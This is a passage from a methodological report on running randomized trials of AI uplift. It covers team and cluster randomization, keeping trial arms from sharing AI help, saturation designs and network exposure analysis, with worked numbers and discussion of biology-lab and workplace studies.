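Splitting teams is a reasonable choice for a first study that asks whether an AI system has any effect, provided that members have separate tasks and little reason to talk. It also suits a company that wants to show a benefit and would accept an underestimate, if it can rule out queues and demoralization. For a study meant to show that uplift is small, whole teams are the better unit to randomize, even if this considerably reduces power. If the budget doesn't cover enough teams, the study will have to report a wide confidence interval.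 Researchers who want to learn how large s is can use a different design that varies the share of members with access from team to team.

### When only one arm works in teams

Some experiments need individuals in one arm and teams in the other, for example to test whether one person with AI can match a group of four without it. Statisticians call this design partially nested because only the team arm has clusters.

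Ju and Aral (2026) ran a large experiment of this type in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, although they don't describe it that way. They recruited people online to create advertisements and randomized each person on arrival to work with a human partner or an AI agent. The final sample had 1,258 people with an AI partner and 976 people in about 490 human pairs. The AI group submitted 50% more advertisements per worker than the human pairs.

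People in the AI arm worked independently, so each person is a separate unit. In the human arm, two partners shared a workspace, so the pair is the unit. Treating all 2,234 people as independent would overstate the precision of the human arm, and applying a single design effect to everybody would understate the precision of the AI arm.

The experiment also shows how partly nested trials can lose the benefit of randomization. In 83 of the human pairs (14%), one partner dropped out or ran out of time, and Ju and Aral excluded those sessions. An AI agent can't drop out, so this exclusion could affect only one arm. If impatient people were more likely to quit, the remaining human pairs would be more patient than the people in the AI arm. The arms looked similar in age, gender and employment, which is reassuring but is only weak evidence that they were similar in patience.

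Ju and Aral acknowledge that their experiment had no arm in which people worked alone without AI. Their result therefore compares an AI partner with a human partner and doesn't measure uplift over one person working unaided.

The Procter & Gamble experiment comes closer to covering all the estimands. Its 550 units were 309 individuals and 241 pairs, each working with or without AI. Comparing individuals with and without AI gives the lone-actor effect, and the same comparison among pairs gives the effect of access for a whole pair. Comparing individuals with AI to pairs without it is partly nested. The only missing estimand is the effect of one AI user in a team, because no pair had AI for just one partner.

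A partly nested trial can estimate the difference between arms more precisely if it puts more people in the team arm than in the solo arm. Suppose 96 people are available, each lone AI user and each team of four hands in one product, and the products vary equally in quality in both arms. Putting 48 people in each arm gives 48 solo products and 12 team products. Using 32 lone AI users and 16 teams instead lowers the variance of the estimated difference by 10%. Researchers should randomize people to arms before forming teams. If people choose their teams first and those left over work alone, the solo arm may consist of people others did not want to work with.

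### Allocating a small number of teams

With 24 teams, simple randomization can easily produce unequal arms. In about a third of draws, the arms' average baseline scores will differ by more than 0.4 standard deviations of team scores. This can happen in large trials too. Torgerson describes a breast screening trial with 87 general practices and 50,000 women in which the arms still differed in socioeconomic status.

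Researchers should recruit all participants, form the teams and give the baseline test before randomization. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends measuring domain expertise and experience with AI at this stage, because both are expected to influence how much a person gains from the system. The most useful summary for a team is probably its average on each measure, along with the score of its best or weakest member if the task depends on that person.

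Researchers can then stratify by dividing the teams into similar groups and randomizing within each group. If six laboratories have four teams each, two teams in every laboratory can get AI, and differences between laboratories cancel out. This works only if teams in the same laboratory don't help one another. It also fails when researchers stratify on too many characteristics. With 24 teams, three characteristics with two levels each make eight groups with an average of three teams, and a group of three can't be split evenly between two arms.

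Pairing is the most extreme form of stratification. Researchers divide the 24 teams into 12 pairs of similar teams, then toss a coin to decide which team in each pair gets AI. Hemming and Taljaard warn that pairing tends to be less useful than it seems. One reason is that an analysis of 12 differences has 11 degrees of freedom instead of 22, so matching has to reduce the variance by about 9% to make up for the loss. Matching on a good baseline test will easily achieve that, but matching on age and job title may not. If one team drops out, its partner's result also becomes hard to use.

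Constrained randomization can balance the arms on several characteristics at once. There are 2,704,156 ways to divide 24 teams into two arms of 12. A computer can score each division by how much the arms differ in baseline skill, AI experience and laboratory, keep the most balanced tenth, and choose one of those at random. The method uses exact scores, so researchers don't have to divide skill into "high" and "low". It requires all the teams to be ready at the same time. If teams arrive one by one, researchers can use minimization, which assigns each new team to help keep the arms balanced.

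Too many constraints can undermine the draw. If every acceptable division puts the same two teams in the same arm, those teams are effectively one unit. Hemming and Taljaard also advise adjusting the analysis for the characteristics the researchers used to restrict the draw.

Whoever recruits participants should not know or be able to guess the next assignment. In a block of four teams with two places in each arm, a recruiter who has seen the first three assignments knows the fourth, and could hold back a weak team until the next place is in the comparison arm. Randomizing all teams at once, after the membership list is final, prevents this. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to report who did the randomization and when, which software and random seed they used, and how they concealed the assignments.

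### Recruiting members after the draw

Randomizing teams makes the arms comparable only if the assignment can't influence who joins each team. Suppose researchers recruit 24 team leaders, tell each one whether the team will have AI, and then let the leaders find three members each. An offer to work with a powerful AI system may attract people who are good with computers. If the members of the AI teams would score 6 points higher than the comparison members without AI, the study will report an uplift of 6 points even if the system has no effect.

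The bias could also go in the opposite direction, because leaders of comparison teams know that their members will have to manage without AI and may look harder for experts. Hemming and Taljaard consider this unpredictability the main danger of cluster randomization, and more serious than contamination. They think it can turn a trial into something close to an observational study.

Torgerson gives several examples from medicine. In the trial of counselling for people at risk of heart disease, patients knew what they were agreeing to, and the comparison arm was more attractive because it required less of them. Nearly twice as many people joined the comparison arm, and those who accepted counselling were less likely to be smokers at the start. In a trial of diabetes care, practices in the treatment arm identified about 25% more eligible patients than practices in the other arm, although their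 patient lists were slightly shorter.

A trial can lose people after randomization without any visible imbalance between groups. In a trial of a violence-prevention course, schools taught the course to all pupils, but researchers included only the 66% whose parents returned consent forms. They followed up 82% of those, or 54% of all pupils in the randomized schools. We don't know how including the other 46% would have changed the result.

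Some uplift studies will need to replace team members who fall ill or leave during a project that takes weeks. Researchers can prepare by recruiting reserves before randomization and assigning each one to a team in advance. If they have to recruit afterwards, Hemming and Taljaard recommend using an independent recruiter who doesn't know the team's arm, and giving candidates for both arms the same information. Researchers can partly check for bias by comparing members' characteristics across arms, as Hahn, Puffer and colleagues (2005) did with participants' ages in *Methodological bias in cluster randomised trials*. A clear difference in age or baseline skill between late recruits to the two arms would suggest biased recruitment, though similar ages wouldn't prove that the recruits were equally able or keen.

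## Recruiting and running the study so that the arms stay apart

Whatever unit researchers randomize, AI help can still cross between the arms if participants meet, share equipment or keep in touch after hours. The experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested recruiting people from scattered places, scheduling the arms at different times, handing out laptops that block AI websites, and monitoring the comparison arm. They also suggested designing rewards that encourage people to follow the rules, and offering an amnesty afterwards to anyone who broke them.

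Paskov and colleagues rate interference as a familiar problem that standard remedies don't adequately solve in studies of language models. They don't estimate how well each remedy works, and they leave the side effects to future research. In general, the remedies make a study less realistic. A short study with strict rules keeps the arms apart but may not show much about how people use AI over months, with their own devices and their friends around. One expert, speaking of a cybersecurity study, asked, "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?"

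Measures that keep the arms apart can make a study less realistic, and how much depends on the threat model. Isolating participants from one another suits a study of lone actors, whereas a study of teams should keep the teams apart but let teammates interact.

### Before assignment

Before anyone learns which arm they are in, researchers should ask applicants which other applicants they know and how they heard about the study. If researchers ask later, a comparison participant might deny knowing an AI user, or might have befriended one because of the AI.

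Researchers can then assign friends to the same arm. Suppose 96 people will work alone, and they include ten pairs of friends. Assigning everyone separately would split about five of the pairs between the arms. Assigning each pair as one unit prevents this and leaves 86 units. If friends' scores have an intraclass correlation of 0.3, this raises the variance of the estimate by about 6%, as if six people had dropped out. That increase seems worth accepting to prevent spillover between friends, which mostly happens in the evenings, when researchers can't observe it.

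The method works poorly when acquaintances form chains. If Ana knows Ben and Ben knows Carla, all three belong in one unit. Within a single class or laboratory, such chains may connect everyone, and the whole class or laboratory then becomes the unit to randomize. The method also doesn't account for friendships that begin during the study.

A study of individuals could also reduce spillover at the recruitment stage by accepting only one or two people from any class or employer, so that few participants already share a group chat or a folder. Recruitment then takes longer and costs more. A more varied sample also usually has more varied scores, so the study needs more people.

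Scattered recruitment has another drawback in team studies, because four strangers may cooperate less well than a real group. Researchers could instead recruit existing teams, one from each organisation, whose members know each other but nobody on another team. But teams from 24 organisations will probably differ more than teams formed at random from one pool. If this raised the intraclass correlation from 0.1 to 0.3, the minimum detectable effect (MDE) of the 24-team trial would rise from 0.68 to 0.83 standard deviations.

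### While the study runs

Separate rooms stop comparison participants from watching AI users or chatting with them at the bench. This makes the study only slightly less realistic if participants are meant to work alone, but the room becomes part of the treatment. If the AI room is quieter or has better staff, any resulting improvement in performance will look like uplift from AI.

Even a small difference between rooms matters. If rooms account for 1% of the variation in scores and each arm has 76 people in a single room, the design effect is 1 + 75 × 0.01 = 1.75, so the variance of the estimate is 1.75 times what an analysis of independent people would assume. Analysts can't correct this afterwards, because with one room per arm they can't separate the effect of the room from the effect of the AI system. Using several small rooms per arm helps. So does swapping the rooms halfway through,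 provided that staff first clear away notes and reset the instruments.

Running the arms in separate shifts requires only one laboratory and keeps them from competing for the same instruments. But the morning staff may be more helpful than the afternoon staff, and the afternoon group can be affected by what the morning group leaves behind, such as a badly adjusted instrument or a useful note on a whiteboard. Letting participants choose their shift would be worse, because people who are free in the mornings may differ from those who are free in the afternoons. Researchers can alternate the arms between morning and afternoon from day to day, but then only people who are free all day could take part.

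Individual accounts keep comparison participants out of AI users' chat histories and folders and let researchers see who opened which file, but they don't stop anyone from lending a password. In a team study, requiring each member to use a private account could be unrealistic, since a real group might well share one screen. Giving each team its own account keeps its chats and files separate from other teams' while letting members share them.

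Giving each arm its own supplies and instruments prevents one participant's mistake, or careful adjustment, from affecting results in the other arm. This is expensive and can itself bias the comparison. If a faulty batch reaches only the comparison arm, that arm's worse results will look like a benefit of AI. Researchers can avoid this by dividing every delivery between the arms before anyone opens it, and by checking both sets of instruments against the same standard.

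Rules on talking are the only measure here that can limit conversations outside the building, and they depend entirely on participants' goodwill. People can follow a specific rule, such as not discussing the task with anyone outside their team until the study ends on a stated date. A ban on all contact would be harder to obey, and participants who broke it would have a reason to hide conversations they might otherwise have mentioned. Even the specific rule makes the study somewhat less realistic, because a lone actor may have a knowledgeable friend to ask.

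Rewards should depend on reaching the same fixed standard in both arms. Participants then have no reason to obstruct each other, although friends still have a reason to help. Paskov and colleagues note that strong rewards imitate the motivation of a real attacker but also tempt the comparison arm to cheat. Weakening the rewards reduces cheating, but participants may then try less hard than the people they represent.

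Staff also need rules about how they help participants. If each arm has its own staff, the influence of a gifted helper in one arm can be mistaken for an effect of AI, and if the same staff serve both arms, they can carry tips across. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a clear standard for when observers may step in and how they can avoid influencing the results. A written list of permitted help, with staff rotating between the arms, would largely solve both problems, but the help will feel stilted and some participants will stay stuck for longer than they would with a sympathetic colleague nearby.

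### Keeping records and asking afterwards

Logs let researchers find out afterwards how much contact there was between arms, though they don't prevent spillover. Useful entries include who was in which room and when, whom the staff helped and for how long, who waited for an instrument, and which accounts opened, copied or forwarded a file. AI systems record their users' conversations automatically, so researchers have to take extra care to document the comparison arm equally well. Constant recording raises privacy concerns and may make people behave more carefully than they would in private. It also misses what happens at home, so a log that shows no contact is weak evidence that there was none.

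An amnesty survey can cover some of that gap. Once participants have handed in their final work, researchers promise that no answer will affect anyone's pay. They then ask comparison participants whether anyone with AI access told or showed them something about the task, what it was, and whether they changed what they were doing. AI users should be asked whom they helped. If eight AI users remember advising comparison participants and only two comparison participants remember any advice, the survey is missing a good deal. If there is a bonus for following the rules, researchers should pay it before the survey so that nobody can lose it by confessing. Announcing the amnesty at the start might encourage people to break the rules.

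The experts suggested removing the data of people who broke the rules, but this can introduce a new bias. In a hypothetical comparison arm of 48 people, 12 get help from AI users that raises their scores by 10 points. AI also raises everyone's score in the AI arm by 10 points. The other 36 comparison participants would score 50 without help.

| What the 12 would have scored without help | Estimate if the 12 stay in | Estimate if researchers remove them | True effect |
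|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (the keenest seek help) | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 40 (the weakest seek help) | 7.5 | 7.5 | 10 |

Removing the 12 makes the comparison arm less like the AI arm, which still contains people like them. In the second row, the two estimates agree but both are too low, so agreement doesn't show that sharing was harmless. It is safer to keep everyone in the main analysis and report the results without the rule-breakers beside it.

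### The Active Site trial

Active Site, an American research nonprofit, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. An independent statistician randomized them individually in a single batch, 77 to AI plus the internet and 76 to the internet alone. Each person worked independently, so the trial estimates the effect of AI on lone actors.

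The two arms worked in separate spaces during the same morning and afternoon sessions. Participants chose a session, and the statistician then randomized within it, so the time of day can't explain a difference between the arms. Participants worked on study laptops and phones with messaging, email and chatrooms blocked, and they could read online forums but not post. The researchers banned studying the tasks at home. Staff mixed the two arms' samples before assessment, and the assessors did not know who had AI.

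These measures make it hard for a comparison participant to watch an AI user at work or to message one during a session, but they don't prevent conversation outside the laboratory. The participants arrived and left at the same hours, five days a week. Some may have been classmates, since 81% were undergraduates from the Boston area, recruited partly through advertisements at local universities. Hong and colleagues don't report how many knew each other, and they describe no rule on face-to-face talk between the arms and no check for spillover. In the exit survey, 4 of the 76 comparison participants admitted using AI themselves, but someone who had only copied an AI user's notes could truthfully have answered "no, never".

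As with separate rooms, if each arm kept the same space throughout, the estimated effect of AI includes any effect of differences between the two spaces. People in the same arm could presumably also see one another, so AI users might have picked up tips from other AI users, which a true lone actor could not do.

The evidence on discouragement is better, and comparison participants don't seem to have given up. In each arm, 64 people attended at least 35 sessions, and both arms reported similar effort and frustration. Comparison participants did become more convinced over the study that AI would have helped them, as one would expect of people who felt left out.

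The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI arm did so (5.2%), as did five in the comparison arm (6.6%). The AI arm's rate was 0.79 times the comparison arm's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers had planned for rates of about 40% and 19%, so the tasks were far harder than they expected. At the rate observed in the comparison arm, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

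On single tasks the AI arm usually did somewhat better. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives success rates of 82% in the AI arm against 78% in the control arm on the warm-up task, and 69% against 55% on the easiest core task. On one of the other core tasks the AI arm was slightly behind, at 16% against 18%. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. They estimate that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. Given the model and the data, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval).

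Policymakers may care most about the top of the range. Hong and colleagues conclude that effects above 2.6-fold can probably be ruled out, but this holds only if little of the benefit reached the comparison arm. If a share s of the effect reaches that arm and the measured ratio is R, the true ratio is 1 + (R − 1)/(1 − sR).

| Share s reaching the comparison arm | True ratio if 1.42 was measured | True ratio if 2.62 was measured |
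|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.42 | 2.62 |
| 0.1 | 1.49 | 3.2 |
| 0.2 | 1.59 | 4.4 |
| 0.3 | 1.73 | 8.6 |

This calculation is rough, and the largest ratios are possible only on hard tasks, because a success rate can't exceed 100%. It still shows that modest sharing would barely change the central estimate but could badly weaken the claim to have ruled out a large effect. The value of s in this trial is unknown. It may well be close to zero, since much of the work took manual skill, which is hard to pass on by talking. But participants also had to pick the supplies they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones, and a classmate could easily share that answer.

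Sharing between the arms is a poor explanation for the main result, because partial sharing can shrink the gap but can't put the AI arm behind. The AI arm had four successes and the other arm had five, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### The Los Alamos pilot

Romero-Severson and colleagues separated people much more thoroughly. They isolated each of their ten participants from all the others, including those in the same arm, and observed them while they worked. All ten had the internet, and five also had ChatGPT o1. Everyone could attempt the three-day task twice.

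| Outcome | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The AI arm did better on every row, but an exact test of the first row gives a p-value of 0.52. With five people per arm, the arms would have to differ by at least four successes to reach significance. Romero-Severson and colleagues describe the results as consistent with uplift and ask for larger studies to measure it. They also argue that studies like this should aim to describe in detail how people use the AI system, and that formal hypothesis tests make little sense when participants vary so much. Description is a reasonable aim for a study of ten people, but a developer can't use it to determine whether uplift is below a threshold.

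Isolating participants prevents them from copying each other in the laboratory, whether between arms or within them, so the pilot's setting was closer to a lone actor's than the Active Site trial's was. Tips could still have spread through evening conversations and the experts' help. Isolation is also hard to scale up, because ten people can take turns or have a room each, but 153 people in 39 sessions would need a small building.

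### Signs of leftover spillover

Researchers can look for traces of spillover that got past these measures, although each trace has an innocent explanation.

One sign of spillover is that comparison participants who know AI users do better than those who don't. But this difference could have another cause, because well-connected or sociable students may be better at the task, and someone with five friends in the study is more likely to know an AI user than someone with one. The list of acquaintances collected before assignment allows a fairer test. Among comparison participants who named exactly one friend, researchers can compare those whose friend got AI with those whose friend didn't. Chance decided which friends got AI, so popularity is unlikely to explain a difference. The test requires that the researchers assigned the friends separately. It also has little power, so finding no difference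 is only weak evidence against spillover. With ten people in each group, the true difference must be about 1.3 standard deviations for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Matching text is more direct evidence of contact, especially if a comparison participant's notes repeat an AI user's wording or an unusual mistake. Matching correct steps are weak evidence because there may be only one right way to do them. Even a shared mistake can come from a common source, such as a popular web page that one person found by searching and the AI system was trained on. Participants in both arms of the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, so some overlap was likely even without contact.

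Researchers can estimate the overlap that arises without contact from people who had little chance to meet. In a trial with morning and afternoon sessions, they could count how often comparison participants' notes match those of AI users in the same session and in the other session. More matches within sessions would suggest contact, if staff gave both sessions the same help. Time stamps can then show who wrote a matching passage first. Hong and colleagues kept participants' notebooks, chat logs and search histories, so they probably have the data for this check.

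A gap between the arms that narrows over time is the most ambiguous sign of spillover. The comparison arm may be catching up through shared advice or through practice, or the AI arm may have run out of room to improve. On the Active Site warm-up task, half of the AI arm had succeeded after about two days and half of the comparison arm after about three. By the end, the success rates were 82% in the AI arm and 78% in the comparison arm. Everybody had unlimited attempts at a task that most people eventually managed, so the rates would probably have converged even without contact between the arms.

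The gap also narrowed at Los Alamos, from two people after the first attempt to one after the second. Four comparison participants and two AI users had failed the first time and could try again, and half of each group succeeded. The comparison arm gained more successes because more of its members had a second attempt. Stuck participants also got brief guidance from an expert before that attempt, so the comparison arm had more chances to receive human help.

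Two arms can also perform similarly because the AI gave bad advice, rather than because participants shared answers across arms. On the one Active Site task where the AI arm had a slightly lower success rate, AI users submitted their first request for supplies sooner, but the two arms requested the correct supplies at similar rates. Shared answers would produce that pattern too, but the chat transcripts show that the AI models often recommended the wrong items. Bad advice is the more likely explanation here, since the AI users had few right answers to pass on.

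## Designs that measure spillover

Friendship lists and matching notes can suggest that AI help reached people without access, but they rarely show how much that help raised their scores. To measure this, researchers have to randomly vary how many of a participant's teammates have AI. The usual method is two-stage randomization. Researchers first randomly assign each team a saturation, the share of its members who will have AI access, and then randomly choose those members. In a team of four with a saturation of 50%, two members have access and two don't.

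Teammates can talk and share files as they normally would, but only the chosen members may use the AI system. If the others borrow a login, researchers can no longer separate the effect of a teammate's advice from the effect of using AI directly.

Vaccine researchers have long been interested in such designs because vaccinating some people can protect their neighbours. The designs also suit studies of advice. In *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, researchers in Honduras randomly assigned each village a dosage (the share of its households to be treated), then randomly chose which households would receive the programme.

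### Four effects from one experiment

Suppose researchers randomize 24 teams of four, with eight teams at each of three saturations, and score every member individually. In this invented example, the average scores are:

| Share of the team with AI | Members without AI | Members with AI | Whole team |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | – | 40 |
| Half | 44 | 52 | 48 |
| All | – | 54 | 54 |

In 2008 Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran defined four effects for experiments of this kind. Write Y(1, p) for the average score of members with AI in teams with saturation p, and Y(0, p) for the average score of their teammates without it. With no-AI teams as the baseline, the effects are:

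| Effect | Definition | In half-access teams |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Y(1, p) − Y(0, p) | 52 − 44 = 8 |
| Indirect, or spillover | Y(0, p) − Y(0, 0) | 44 − 40 = 4 |
| Total | Y(1, p) − Y(0, 0) | 52 − 40 = 12 |
| Overall | p × Y(1, p) + (1 − p) × Y(0, p) − Y(0, 0) | 48 − 40 = 8 |

The total effect is always the direct effect plus the spillover. The direct and overall effects are both 8 here by coincidence. In full-access teams everyone has AI, so the total and overall effects are both 54 − 40 = 14.

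Papers name these effects differently. *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (Baird, Bohren and colleagues, 2017) uses "total causal effect" for what Hudgens and Halloran call the overall effect. The "total effects" reported in two studies may therefore come from comparing different groups.

A trial that split every team in half and compared AI users with their teammates would measure an uplift of 8 points. A trial that gave AI to everyone on some teams and no one on the others would measure 14. Both estimates would be correct, because the first is the advantage of AI users over their teammates and the second is what a team gains when all its members have access.

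The three-group design also measures *s*, the share of the AI effect that reaches people without access, which the split-team trial alone couldn't measure. In the half-access teams, *s* is 4/12, or a third.

The direct effect alone can be badly misleading. Suppose AI users in half-access teams monopolise an instrument, so that they average 44 and their teammates 36. The direct effect is 8, but the team's average is 40, the same as without AI. If users instead post every useful answer in the team chat, everyone might score 54, giving a direct effect of zero and an overall effect of 14. Baird and colleagues describe a similar pattern for deworming.

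When a team hands in one joint product, non-users have no separate score, so researchers can estimate only the overall effect at each saturation. This is still useful because the overall effect at 25% is the effect of having one AI user in a team of four, if the threat model allows for picking the user at random.

All of this assumes that AI help stays inside the team, an assumption statisticians call partial interference. Hudgens and Halloran allow teammates to affect each other in any way but require that one team's assignment has no effect on another team. If tips reach the no-AI teams and raise them from 40 to 42, the estimated spillover falls from 4 points to 2, the total effect from 12 to 10 and the effect of full access from 14 to 12. The direct effect stays at 8 because its estimate doesn't use the no-AI teams. Two-stage randomization therefore still requires separate rooms, accounts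 and supplies for each team.

### What the third group costs

Spreading 24 teams over three groups instead of two makes every comparison less precise. Under the assumptions of the earlier 24-team trial (a standard deviation of 20 points and an intraclass correlation of 0.3), the average score of a team's four members has a variance of 120 + 280/4 = 190. The average of only two members has a variance of 120 + 280/2 = 260, because individual differences cancel out less with fewer people.

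The spillover estimate compares two people in each of eight half-access teams with four people in each of eight no-AI teams. Its variance is 260/8 + 190/8 = 56.25, which gives a standard error of 7.5 points and a minimum detectable effect (MDE) of about 22 points. The table gives the MDE for other ways of using the same 96 people.

| Teams with no AI / half access / full access | Full access against none | Spillover | Direct effect |
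|---|---|---|---|
| 12 / 0 / 12 | 16.5 | – | – |
| 0 / 24 / 0 | – | – | 10 |
| 11 / 13 / 0 | – | 18 | 14 |
| 8 / 8 / 8 | 20 | 22 | 19 |

The true effects in the example are 14, 4 and 8 points, so the three-group study would probably miss at least one of them. It has about a 49% chance of detecting the effect of full access, compared with 66% if researchers left out the half-access teams, and only about an 8% chance of detecting the spillover. An 80% chance of detecting the 4-point spillover would require about 221 half-access teams and 221 no-AI teams, or nearly 1,770 people.

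A researcher with only 24 teams should therefore usually choose one comparison and use all the teams for it. Failing to detect spillover in the three-group study would be almost no evidence that spillover was absent. Saturation designs are more realistic for short online tasks, where recruiting several hundred teams may be affordable.

Researchers who can run a randomized saturation design must decide which saturations to use and how many teams to assign to each. Baird and colleagues derived standard errors for these choices. If researchers care equally about the effect on users and the spillover on non-users, and use only one saturation above zero, the best saturation is 50%. The best share of no-AI teams is between 41% and 50%, because those teams serve as the baseline for both estimates. For teams of four with an intraclass correlation of 0.3, their formula gives 46%, or 11 of 24 teams.

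Even specialists have allocated clusters inefficiently. Baird and two of her co-authors had earlier run a cash-transfer experiment in Malawi with 55% of clusters in the comparison group. Their later calculations show that 45%, with a different split among the remaining clusters, would have measured spillover more precisely without estimating the effect on recipients any less precisely. Berk Özler, one of the co-authors, writes in the World Bank's *Power Calculation Software for Randomized Saturation Experiments* that they would have designed the experiment differently had they known this in 2007.

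Adding more saturations lets researchers see whether spillover grows steadily or levels off, but it makes the average effect harder to detect. Baird and colleagues calculated this loss of precision for 100 clusters of ten people with an intraclass correlation of 0.1. With half the clusters fully treated and half untreated, the standard error of the treatment effect was 0.087 standard deviations. With five equally common saturations (0, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%), the standard error of the average effect on treated people was 0.113. Matching the first design's precision would take about 69% more clusters. The loss occurs even if the effect is the same at every saturation, and it is larger when members of a cluster are more alike.

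If the main question is how the effect changes with saturation, the best design uses two saturations far apart, such as 15% and 85%, and needs no untreated clusters. With teams of four, the nearest equivalent is to have one AI user in some teams and three in others. This design could show whether three users make a difference compared with one, but it couldn't measure uplift over a team without AI.

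These recommendations assume that clusters don't affect each other and that the average outcome depends only on how many people are treated. *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022) relaxes both assumptions and finds that the best design can change. An uplift researcher who expects the team leader's access to matter more than other members' access should randomize the leader's access separately.

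### When participants form a network

Saturation is a natural measure when people belong to separate teams. It works less well when participants work alone but know one another, because their contacts may not form separate groups. For example, Ana may know Ben and Carla while Ben knows only Ana. Aronow and Samii (2013), in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, handle such cases with an exposure mapping, a rule that places each participant in an exposure category based on everyone's assignments and information about that participant, such as a list of friends.

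A simple rule for an uplift study has four categories:

- has AI, and at least one friend has it
- has AI, but no friend does
- has no AI, but at least one friend does
- has no AI, and neither does any friend

Researchers can estimate spillover by comparing people without AI who have an AI-using friend with people without AI who don't. But they can't simply subtract one average from the other, because people with more friends in the study are more likely to have an AI-using friend. If a coin toss decides each person's access, someone with one friend in the study has a 50% chance of having a friend with AI, while someone with five has a 97% chance.

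If half the participants have one friend and score 50, and the other half have five friends and score 60, the apparent spillover is about 6 points even when friends' advice has no effect. Participants with AI-using friends average 56.6 because most of them have five friends, while the rest average 50.6.

Aronow and Samii correct this by weighting each score by one divided by the participant's probability of being in that category. Researchers know these probabilities because they ran the lottery and recorded the friendships beforehand. In the example, weighting removes the false spillover by bringing both averages to 55 in expectation.

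With this correction, a single odd score can move the estimate a long way, because a person with five friends, none of whom got AI, counts 16 times as much as a person with one friend who didn't get it. People with no friends in the study can never have an AI-using friend, so researchers have to leave them out of this comparison.

Aronow and Samii tested the method in simulated experiments on real friendship networks from American schools. The simulated treatment led students with treated friends to take part in roughly 0.5 more activities. A simple comparison of averages overstated this effect by 0.42, and its 95% confidence intervals never contained the true effect in 500 runs. The weighted estimates had no noticeable bias.

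They also applied it to a real experiment with 56 middle schools. Researchers randomly chose 28 schools to host a programme against student conflict, then invited a random half of the eligible students in each to take part. Students had already named the schoolmates they spent time with. At the end of the year, the researchers asked whether students had worn a wristband showing support for the programme, and almost no eligible students in the 28 schools without the programme had worn one.

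| Eligible students in schools with the programme | Estimated increase in wearing a wristband |
|---|---|
| Not invited, no invited friends | 6 percentage points |
| Not invited, at least one invited friend | 15 points |
| Invited | About 30 points |

The first estimate is compatible with no effect, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to 18 points. The effect of having an invited friend is much clearer, with an interval of roughly 8 to 23 points. A study that used uninvited schoolmates as its comparison group would have missed a substantial part of the programme's effect. However, wearing a wristband is much easier to copy than a laboratory technique.

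The method depends on an accurate map. Suppose one AI-using friend adds 2 points to a participant's score and three add 6, but the map records only whether a participant has *any* AI-using friend. Aronow and Samii show that the estimate is then a weighted average of the outcomes within that category, with weights that depend on how the study assigned access. Giving AI to 70% of participants instead of 50% would raise the estimated spillover, even if participants responded to their friends' help in the same way. The usual confidence intervals may also be invalid.

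A map can also miss connections. If the researchers don't know about a group chat, some of the people they classify as having no exposure will be reading AI-written advice there. The baseline is then too high and the estimated spillover too low. Asking participants before assignment about shared chats and classes, as well as friends, would make this mistake less likely.

### What an ordinary analysis still estimates

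Many studies will have neither varied saturations nor a reliable map. *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference* (Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens, 2017) shows that comparing arms can still estimate the expected average treatment effect if spillover is limited. This is the effect of changing one person's access while everyone else's stays the same, averaged over all participants and all assignments the randomization could have produced.

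Ana and Ben illustrate the definition. Ana gains 20 points from access if Ben doesn't have it and 15 if he does. If a coin toss decides Ben's access, her expected gain is 17.5 points, which is what the study with separate coin tosses reported. *Rerandomization under Interference* (2026) notes that some researchers call the same quantity the average direct effect.

The ordinary estimate approaches this quantity as a study grows only if each person's score shares influences with a small fraction of the other participants' scores. The researchers don't need to know who influences whom. A study of several hundred people who each have two or three friends in it would probably meet this condition. A study would not meet it if one participant wrote notes that everybody read, because that person's assignment could change every score.

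The method of assignment also affects the estimate. If researchers give AI to exactly one member of each pair, the expected average treatment effect for Ana and Ben is still 17.5, but the researchers' estimate is 10. Ana has AI only when Ben doesn't, so the data can't separate the effect of her access from the effect of his. Sävje and colleagues show that recruiting more pairs doesn't remove this bias if paired people affect each other. Pairing strangers with similar test scores is therefore much safer than pairing friends.

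The direct effect of 8 points in the half-access teams has the same problem, because a user there has one teammate with AI and a non-user has two. Suppose a person's own access did nothing and each AI-using teammate added 3 points. Non-users would gain 6 points and users only 3, so the direct effect would be −3 points even though using AI harmed nobody. This imbalance can matter in a team of four, but it would hardly matter in a group of 100, where a user would have 49 AI-using colleagues and a non-user 50.

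Sävje and colleagues also warn that ordinary confidence intervals may be too narrow, because one person's assignment can shift several people's scores together. For teams of four in which everyone affects everyone else, their upper bound on the error shrinks as the number of teams grows, so 96 people provide about the same assurance as 24 independent people.

The result from Sävje and colleagues means that many studies with spillover still estimate something meaningful, but it may not be the effect a decision requires. These studies estimate the typical effect of one person's access in the experiment as run, with some of that person's contacts also using AI. This is neither the effect on a lone actor nor the effect of giving everybody access. Sävje and colleagues point out that under such weak assumptions, no method can reliably recover the effect of giving everybody access compared with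 nobody, however large the sample. A developer who needs to know what a fully equipped team can do therefore has to observe such teams.

### Copilot users and their coworkers

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) looked for team effects in one of the largest workplace experiments with AI. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 firms randomly gave about half of 7,137 office workers access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for email, meetings and documents. Access reduced time spent on email by 1.3 hours a week but did not significantly change time spent in meetings.

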